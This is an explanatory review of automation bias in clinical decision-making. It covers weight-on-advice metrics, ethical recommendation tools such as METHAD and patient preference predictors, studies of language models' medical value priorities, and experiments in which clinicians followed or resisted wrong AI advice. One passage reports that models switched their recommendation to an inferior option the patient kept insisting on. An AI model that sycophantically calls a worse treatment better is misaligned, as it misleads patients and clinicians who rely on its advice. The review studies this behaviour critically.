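# Automation bias and the moral effect of AI ethical advice in medicine

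## What does it mean for a clinician to defer to an AI, and how is it measured?

A decision aid is any software that gives a clinician an alert, a score, a prediction or a recommendation about a patient. Most are routine, like the pop-up that warns a doctor that two drugs interact. Newer ones built on AI estimate who is likely to survive, and some give advice on moral questions, such as whether to go on treating a dying patient or who should get the last bed in intensive care. The clinician normally makes the final decision, so the advice's effect on patients depends on how clinicians use it.

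Suppose a doctor has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. From their charts, she estimates that with the bed, patient A would have a 60% chance of surviving and patient B a 55% chance. Her hospital's rule is that the likelier survivor goes first, so she leans towards A. Then she opens the decision aid, which also estimates 55% for B but only 40% for A, and recommends B. She reconsiders, lowers her estimate for A to 54%, and gives B the bed.

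That outcome depended on the content of the advice and how far the doctor moved towards it. If she had moved half as far, to 57%, A would have got the bed. A would also have got it if the software had put A at 58%, since she would hardly have moved. A recommendation's moral effect is the difference it makes to what is done to patients, judged by some stated ethical standard. It depends on both the advice and how far people follow it, so slightly bad advice that everybody follows can do much more harm than terrible advice that everybody ignores, which has no effect.

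### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking available evidence that contradicts it. The doctor has so far only changed her mind, which is not a fault. The idea comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of the same tendency in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

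Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A doctor makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice. For example, she gives B the bed because the software ranked him first, but the software didn't factor in a signed statement in his chart that he does not want intensive care. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because no prompt came. For example, A is back on the ward and the monitor plainly shows A's blood pressure falling for an hour, but the decision aid doesn't raise the alert it should, and the doctor does nothing.

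Despite its name, a commission error can consist of doing nothing, if that was the advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave medical students a simulated prescribing system that gave some false alarms, and counted a commission error whenever a student left out a safe medicine because of one. By the same logic, a doctor who wrongly refuses A the bed on the software's advice has made a commission error, even though it looks like neglect from A's side.

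Attributing omission errors to an aid requires knowing how often people miss the same events without it. The psychologist Linda Skitka made this comparison for NASA. In *Automation*, she had 80 students respond to 100 events in a flight simulator and gave half of them a monitoring aid that flagged the events but failed to flag six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that conflicted with the gauges, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the gauges were always accurate. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so an aid can be worth having even if it causes new errors.

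### Saving effort, or trusting too much

One explanation for why people defer to a machine is that they save mental effort where they can, and following its cue is easier than going through the gauges or the chart. The other is that they think the machine is better than it is. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), and Jovchevski and colleagues take from them the view that the errors come from overtrust.

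The evidence doesn't show whether belief in the machine or the effort of checking it matters more. Skitka's group found in 2000 that people who believed in the superiority of computers made somewhat more commission errors, but the link was weak. It had been strong in their earlier work, where all the contrary information was easy to get. They suggested that beliefs about the machine matter most when checking takes no effort, and that effort matters more when checking is work. This seems plausible, and Bengio and colleagues describe a later experiment with 2,784 people that fits with both factors playing a part. Participants let an AI's wrong suggestions stand more often when correcting them took extra effort, and also when they already thought well of AI.

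The two accounts suggest different doctors. One sees "B" on the screen and never opens B's chart. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, and they think it is a kind of negligence. The other doctor opens the chart, reads the signed refusal, supposes that the software must have allowed for it somehow, and gives B the bed anyway. They call this strong automation bias, in which the person sees the contrary evidence and overrides it, and they think it involves treating the machine as a higher authority.

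Both forms of automation bias require contrary evidence that was accessible to the clinician. For Jovchevski and colleagues, this means information that someone with the right expertise could recognise as contradictory with reasonable effort. A patient's refusal on the front page of the chart meets this standard, but one in a scanned letter on page 212 probably doesn't if the doctor has ten minutes to decide. Missing that letter would then be a mistake, but not automation bias.

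The weak form is hard to tell from the strong in practice because people can look at information without taking it in. Researchers can log which pages a doctor opens or track the doctor's gaze, as *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* did with doctors who assessed simulated sepsis patients and received safe or unsafe AI advice. But Lyell and colleagues point to human factors studies in which some people made commission errors after viewing all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Researchers relying on a log would classify those people as showing strong automation bias, though some may have weighed the evidence and agreed with the machine, and others may have been tired.

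### How far the doctor moves

Most experiments on advice follow the order of events in the case of the two patients. A person makes a first judgment, receives advice, and makes a final judgment. Researchers then work out the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

The doctor's first estimate for patient A was 60%, the advice was 40%, and her final estimate was 54%. Her weight is (54 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.3, meaning she moved three tenths of the way toward the advice. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it fully. In this case, any weight above 0.25 puts A's estimate below B's 55% and changes who gets the bed.

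The formula is undefined for patient B, because the doctor and the software both said 55% and the denominator is therefore zero. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) had 32 doctors in Vienna each rate the survival chances of 59 patients for scarce intensive care places. They dropped 72 of the 1,888 ratings for this reason. They also capped the weight at 0 and 1, as is common, which hides anyone who reacts to advice by moving away from it. The measure is also overly sensitive when the doctor's first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who goes from 60% to 58% on advice of 58% scores 1, the maximum, for a change that hardly matters.

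The median weight in Vienna was 0.33, but few doctors gave the AI's advice about a third of the weight. In 30% of ratings they did not change their answer at all, and in the rest the median change was halfway towards the AI's. The same average weight can result from very different habits, and which habit a doctor has matters a lot for a patient near the cut-off.

Asking clinicians how much they trust a system can't replace measuring how much they defer to it. The Vienna doctors gave the software a median trust rating of 4 out of 10 and still moved by a third. Those who trusted it more did move more, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.56. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and distinguishes trust from reliance because trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do.

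Researchers can also use weight on advice to test whether the source matters. Algorithm aversion is the habit of discounting advice because it comes from a machine. Psychologists have documented it even where the machine outperforms people, particularly after people have seen the machine make a mistake. Clinicians do not always share this habit. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), 283 palliative care clinicians received identical survival estimates for cancer patients. Half believed that the estimates came from an algorithm, and half that they came from a doctor or nurse. The mean weight was 0.44 for the supposed algorithm and 0.31 for the supposed colleague, although the experimenters had told the algorithm group that the algorithm was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse.

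### Whether the move was right

A weight of 0.3 measures how far the clinician moved toward the software's estimate of 40%, not whether that estimate was accurate. To find out whether deferring helped, we also need to know the correct answer. When the clinician's first judgment and the advice differ and one of them is correct, there are four possible outcomes, depending on which is correct and whether the clinician switches to the advice.

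| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right switching |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong switching (over-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right staying |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong staying (under-reliance) |

When a person's first judgment matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just thought the same, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Researchers therefore have to record the first judgment so that they can set these cases aside. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older scoring method that compares only the advice with the final decision. Under that method, a doctor who was wrong from the start and whose software happened to agree counts as over-reliant.

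*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns the four outcomes into two ratios. Suppose a doctor starts out wrong and the aid is right in 20 cases, and she switches to the aid's answer in 15. Her score for right switching is 0.75. In another 10 cases she starts out right and the aid is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her score for right staying is 0.4. A doctor who always defers scores 1 for switching and 0 for staying, and one who never defers gets the reverse.

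A single combined score doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Their combined score, which counted both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. Participants had not improved at telling good advice from bad. They had only followed the AI more often, and following it every time would have scored 75%.

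That last figure also shows why following advice is not in itself a bias. Suppose the software is right in 70% of the cases where it and the doctor disagree about the bed. If she always yields, she will be wrong in the other 30%, and some of those errors will look awful afterwards, but she would be wrong in 70% if she never yielded. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance neutrally, as the chance that a person picks the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. Judging whether that chance is too high or too low also requires assigning a value to each outcome.

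Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias exists, which some doubt. They rely partly on a 2025 experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 cases an expert dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from an AI. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and worsened it in 38, and they count the 38 as strong automation bias. A sceptic can reply that the experts may have been unsure of themselves and deferred reasonably. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well placed when it matches how good the system is, however confident the user feels.

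That seems right, but picking out the bad switches afterwards can't show that the experts were biased, because any sensible policy of deferring to an imperfect machine will produce some. On the philosophical account that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, bias is a systematic departure from a standard of correctness. The evidence against the pathologists is that they lost more by switching than they gained, but the margin, 38 to 29, is thin.

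### Right by what standard?

Clinicians can check the software's 40% survival estimate for patient A, at least across many patients, because about forty of every hundred who get that figure should survive. The recommendation to give B the bed also assumes that the patient more likely to survive should go first. A colleague could reject that moral position and prefer the patient who has waited longer, or toss a coin when the odds are this close, and no later event would prove either view wrong.

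Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, note that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer, and they separate agreement with a verdict from agreement with the reasons for it. When 121 people chose an AI advisor for everyday dilemmas, the most popular choice, at 40%, was the one that argued from their own values to the opposite decision. The four outcomes above record only verdicts, so a doctor who accepts "B" because of B's odds is counted the same as one who accepts it because the software argued that the young come first.

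Weight on advice can still be measured here, since it needs no right answer. One could ask the doctor to rate from 0 to 100 how strong A's claim to the bed is, before and after the advice, and compute the weight as usual. Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires a standard, which could be the law, a guideline, the patient's known wishes, or the verdict of an expert panel. Advice that the standard rules out is an unsound recommendation, such as sending B to intensive care against his signed refusal. If both patients are willing and have nearly equal odds, the standard may well not settle who should get the bed, and then neither kind of error can be scored. Expert panels have the further weakness that doctors can share a prejudice. In the eye-tracking study, pilot ratings by doctors agreed 93% of the time with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", which is decent evidence about doses of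 fluid and blood pressure drugs. The same agreement about who deserves a bed would be weaker evidence.

Some systems make explicit ethical recommendations, which state what ought to be done in a moral dilemma, such as "give the bed to B". Others contain embedded value judgments, which are moral choices inside output that looks technical. For example, the software in *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* sorts patients into priority classes for intensive care, and so builds in a view about who should get it first.

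## What ethical recommendations do medical AI systems make, and whose values do they reflect?

Few researchers have built a system to give explicit ethical recommendations. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) presented one of the first in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, a prototype called METHAD that rates a proposed treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). METHAD is based on principlism, a widely used approach to medical ethics with four principles: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and distributing care fairly (justice).

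METHAD's user answers 20 questions about the case, such as how likely the treatment is to prolong life, whether the patient is competent to decide, and what the patient wants. The answers pass through a small network of weighted links, first to the relevant ethical principles and then to the final rating. To set the weights, a program started from random guesses and kept refining those whose ratings came closest to human verdicts on 69 cases. The verdicts came from published casebooks or, where a book gave none, from the team's own ethicists, who judged what a hospital ethics committee would most likely decide. So METHAD's values are roughly those of the casebook authors and a few ethicists in Munich.

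If a rating of 0.5 or more counts as approval, METHAD agreed with the human verdicts in 92% of the cases it had learned from and 75% of new cases. Disagreeing with an ethicist isn't always a mistake, but METHAD clearly erred early on when competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions. Its rating for treating them anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many of the training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had been a good reason to treat. The team reduced the problem by adding cases in which the patient's refusal was decisive.

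METHAD can't help a doctor choose between two patients. The team left justice out of it because theories of fair distribution conflict, and countries had recently published very different guidelines on who should get intensive care beds in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Predicting what the patient would want

A patient preference predictor is meant for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Usually a relative tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, but relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical alternative that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want, then predict a patient's wishes from traits such as age, education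 and religion.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning, built on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than people's own partners were.

A prediction of what a patient would want is a factual claim. It becomes an ethical recommendation when combined with the rule that the patient's own wishes should decide. The recommendation is meant to reflect the patient's values, but the data come from other people who resemble the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports the objection that this threatens autonomy. Some ethicists therefore propose training a language model on the patient's own digital footprint, such as social media posts.

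Training records can also be biased. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on these records could predict that a patient wants resuscitation when the lack of an order reflects mistrust of hospitals.

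### Hopes, fears and actual use

*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) collected the reasons given in 44 papers, only one of which drew on empirical research. Supporters mainly hoped that better predictions would get more incapacitated patients the treatment they would have wanted. They also thought AI could take some of the burden off relatives and bring ethics support to small hospitals that have none.

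Critics replied that moral deliberation can't be reduced to correlations, that clinicians would lose practice at it, and that a hospital might tune the system to suit its budget. Some argued that people's preferences are too unstable for any model to predict well. This is a fair objection, and it applies equally to relatives, who have to predict the same preferences. Benzinger and colleagues also found that the debate had neglected how people interact with these systems, although several of the hopes and fears depend on that interaction.

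Doctors have mixed feelings about AI that predicts what incapacitated patients would want. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, asked 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany about a hypothetical preference predictor. Of these, 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones, while 146 feared dehumanised decisions, 55 feared that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, would over-rely on the software, and 46 feared wrong predictions. Because these were free-text answers, more doctors might have agreed with each worry if asked about it directly. One doctor wrote that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate too, which is a good objection to the hope for objectivity. The doctors thought more highly of human ethics consultants, and about four fifths had access to them.

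*Patient preference predictors revisited* found that no patient preference predictor had been used in clinical care in the 18 years since the first proposal. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a researcher preparing for a pilot at a US hospital, though his preparations were still at the conceptual stage. He can check a prediction only if the patient recovers and says what they would have wanted. METHAD's lead author told Relias Media that the team never meant to develop a product for clinical use (*Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*).

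Any clinician can also open a general chatbot on a phone. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, reports ethicists' worries that staff will use a chatbot to avoid a formal ethics consultation. It is unclear how often this happens. One of the ethicists, Craig Klugman, tried Google's Gemini on a handful of cases, and it recommended an ethics consultation every time. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a 2026 review of their use in intensive care, proposes restricting their use for triage and prognosis to supervised research or pilots.

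### The value choice inside a score

Embedded value judgments are harder to avoid, because any score that ranks patients for scarce treatment depends on an assumption about what gives one patient a stronger claim than another. Triage systems in different countries share a broad principle, which *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* describes as putting the greater good first, balanced with individual needs, but designers can turn this principle into a score in many ways.

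The doctor originally estimated that A had a 60% chance of surviving with the intensive care bed and B had a 55% chance. Suppose that without the bed A's chance would be 40% and B's only 10%, and that A is young and would live another 50 years after recovering, while B is old and would live another 10. Three reasonable scores rank them as follows.

| What the score measures | Patient A | Patient B | Who goes first |
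|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 60% | 55% | A |
| Chance of survival that the bed adds | 20 points | 45 points | B |
| Years of life that the bed adds, on average | 10 | 4.5 | A |

The first score favours the patient most likely to survive, even if he might well have lived anyway. The second saves the most lives. The third saves the most years of life, which disadvantages old people. The doctor can't see any of this if the screen shows only "priority: A". The doctor might also reject all three. *Admission to intensive care* notes the argument that random allocation would be fairest to the individual patient.

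A plain survival prediction involves a smaller choice of the same kind, because someone had to decide whether to predict survival to the end of the hospital stay or for a year afterwards. A patient with advanced cancer may be likely to leave the hospital alive but unlikely to live another year.

### Inferring a model's priorities from its choices

Developers don't write formulas like these into language models, so researchers have to infer the models' priorities from their answers. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas that each offer two medically reasonable options. Doctors reviewed 110 cases drafted by language models and rejected 60.

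For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or is neutral towards (0) each of the four principles. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Subtracting the second option's marks from the first's gives a difference, *d*, for each principle, and the researchers then find the weights, *w*, that best fit all the choices:

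log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

A model that consistently chooses the option that respects the patient's wishes, regardless of the other values involved, gets a large weight on autonomy. The last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Chandak and colleagues put each case to 12 models ten times and to 25 US doctors once. The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent where the doctors were divided. Most of the models' answers discussed values on both sides before choosing an option. Even without the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses recommended one of the two options, so these models gave a recommendation much more readily than the chatbot Klugman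 tried.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models because it sets one model's repeated answers against those of 25 different people, and a single doctor asked ten times might be just as consistent. Still, asking the same model again is no substitute for a second opinion, and this limitation matters more if a whole hospital uses one model.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of only 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. The exact shares are uncertain, because when other doctors marked the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the marks on average, and the new marks changed the top principle for half of the models. But mostly the same models remained furthest from the doctors, so that finding seems more reliable. The doctors were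 volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and newer models have since replaced the versions tested.

### Whether the patient's own values change the answer

A low weight on autonomy would matter less if a model adjusted its advice once the patient had stated their wishes. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether four models do this, using one cancer case and one heart disease case. Each model saw each case once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", for a total of 104 trials. The models rated the aggressiveness of their recommended treatment from 1 to 5.

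Every response to a stated preference acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift. This appears to be a mistake, since the largest possible shift is 4 points and the study's own index gives 13% to 27%. Where it was clear which direction the patient would have wanted, one model's ratings moved that way in every condition, but another's did so in only 62.5% of them.

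It's hard to say how large the shift should have been, because a patient with chest pain who dislikes side effects may still need the same tests, and no doctors rated the cases for comparison. The gap between models is more informative. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. If those ratings are comparable, the choice of model made more difference than anything the patient said. Whether they are comparable is very uncertain because the models rated themselves, and with two cases run once each, this is a pilot study.

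Models can also change their recommendations too easily to match what a patient wants. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) found that models had switched their recommendation by the fifth turn in 45.3% of cases when the patient preferred an inferior option, compared with 14.5% when the patient was neutral. Together, the two studies suggest that models may adjust too little when a patient states their values once and too much when the patient keeps insisting. Respect for autonomy requires following a patient's considered wishes among reasonable options without calling a worse treatment better, and neither pattern meets that standard.

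### Who should get scarce treatment

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, where a single drug can cost millions of dollars. Every model favoured justice over the other principles, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. Justice mostly meant sharing resources equally, and less often giving priority to the sickest. An "equal" choice could mean refusing one child an expensive therapy because it would use up too much of the budget.

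The models chose justice mostly in cases where a committee decided, and leaned more towards autonomy and beneficence where a patient or a medical team decided. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. However, they compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case, and committees tend to get the cases about money. The models may have responded to the type of problem rather than to who was deciding. The study also has no doctors' answers for comparison, so it can't show that the models' lean towards equality is unusual.

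*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares models' answers with people's. Two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models set to reason before answering chose that patient 9.4% of the time, and models without that setting did so 24.7% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the models chose at random. They held patients as responsible for harmful behaviour as people did, but rated it more unfair to let that behaviour decide who gets the kidney (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people).

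The difference in values is real, but it doesn't show that the models are wrong. Many ethicists also oppose rationing care by blame, and Hosseini and colleagues say they aim to describe the divergence, not endorse it. The human participants were mainly Western and educated, so "human values" is too broad a label for their answers.

Models also do not always prefer a lottery. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had found that models rarely chose to flip a coin between kidney patients, even when they could. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their own cases, in which the two patients were identical except for the blameworthy behaviour. Once a model disregarded that behaviour, it had no other basis for choosing.

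Even everyday triage advice contains a value judgment about how much unnecessary care to accept to avoid missing an illness. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five models with practising doctors on whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor or have tests. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. The models' advice also depended on how the patient wrote, which is a poor reason for care to differ. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time on the original cases, but about 10 percentage points less often when the same complaint was written in more emotional or colloquial language.

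All of these studies score the models' output, but none observes clinicians receiving it. Gourabathina and colleagues list this as a limitation, and the 25 doctors in the VALUEPRISM study answered the dilemmas without seeing a model's advice. Nobody has yet shown whether a model that gives autonomy a 6% share would lead a doctor to override a patient's refusal, or whether the doctor would notice that the advice mentions the patient's wishes but recommends something else.

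## How often do clinicians follow medical AI advice that is wrong?

Most research on clinicians' deference concerns factual advice, such as diagnoses and drug doses, because researchers can establish when such advice is wrong. Results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion gave a wrong answer four times out of five. In another, dermatologists who had started with the right answer switched to follow wrong advice about one time in seven.

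### Older decision aids

The best-known figure comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), which predates today's AI. It reviewed 74 studies of people using decision aids in medicine, aviation and other fields. Most found that people did better with an aid than without one. But when a clinical aid gave wrong advice, the risk of a wrong decision rose by 26%.

That 26% comes from only four of the 74 studies. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) describes them in more detail. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's written interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. None of these systems interrupted the user or resembled a modern chatbot.

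When the computer's output was wrong, clinicians made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54%). Control groups working without the computer made it in 172 of 407 (42%). Goddard weighted the four studies to get the 26% increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. In absolute terms, wrong output added about 12 errors per 100 cases to the 42 that clinicians would have made anyway. The extra errors could still be serious. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who didn't see it.

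Goddard also found four studies that recorded clinicians' answers both before and after they consulted an aid. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the 6% figure, they switched from wrong to right twice as often, so the aid did more good than harm. But these are percentages of all cases, including those where the aid was right or the clinician was wrong from the start, so they don't measure how often clinicians abandon a right answer when the advice is wrong.

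### Experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported much larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

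| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Part of the 60-point gap among the inexperienced may therefore reflect help from correct suggestions, and part may reflect some images being harder than others. But both effects would have to be large to explain a fall to 20%, so the wrong suggestions probably caused much of it. When a suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists also leaned towards it more than experienced ones did, which is consistent with their following it.

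A smaller study, described in Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, did include the missing comparison, and it tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same examinations alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed they also looked at these cases less often and more briefly. The absence of an AI flag seems to have made them search less. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had ten readers and used images chosen to contain many AI errors.

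Wrong advice from people may mislead clinicians just as easily as wrong advice from AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

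The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought a machine had produced it, but wrong advice harmed their diagnoses just as much. This suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to rely too much on advice, whoever gives it.

Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. So radiologists erred in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors in about 62%. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases per doctor are hardly enough to show that. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error in each case, 25% would have been wrong twice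 by chance.

Doctors can still follow wrong AI advice after being trained to evaluate it critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the original suggestions, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the doctor's list of possible diagnoses, use of evidence and proposed next steps.

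The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. The adjustment can matter a lot with only 22 doctors in each group, because chance may easily put more of the stronger doctors in one group.

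Both figures understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because they average over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores in the affected cases by about 23 points using the raw figure, or 28 using the adjusted one. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But the comparison group received advice without errors, so some of the gap comes from help that the misled doctors didn't get. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also can't show whether warnings help, which a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was designed to test.

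Immediate feedback doesn't always stop clinicians from following wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine doctors were told after every case whether the AI had been right. It was wrong in 11 of 21 cases. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, although on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones. The 50% may not apply to doctors in their own specialty. This was a pilot study that recruited from a paid online panel without checking professional licences, and most participants were nurses, who don't usually make the diagnosis.

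### Experiments in which clinicians resisted it

Intensive care doctors at Imperial College London did much better. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could revise the choice. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors also had to say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

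The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. Including cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises this to 92%, assuming the colleague would have stopped the treatment. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which should be compared with the 83% because neither figure includes requests for help. Doctors often asked for help even before seeing any advice, in 40% of cases, and did so in 57% of cases after unsafe advice.

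It's hard to say how many of the 29% were mistakes. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual sepsis patient, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. A doctor who stopped a safe recommendation may have had a dose in mind that was just as good.

The unsafe advice also influenced the doctors more than one would infer from the 83% figure. Their weight on advice, meaning how far they moved towards the recommended dose, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A doctor could reject an extreme dose and still move towards it. The doctors who moved most also tended to ask for a second opinion, which in a real ward might have undone the harm. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI, and only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the unsafe advice.

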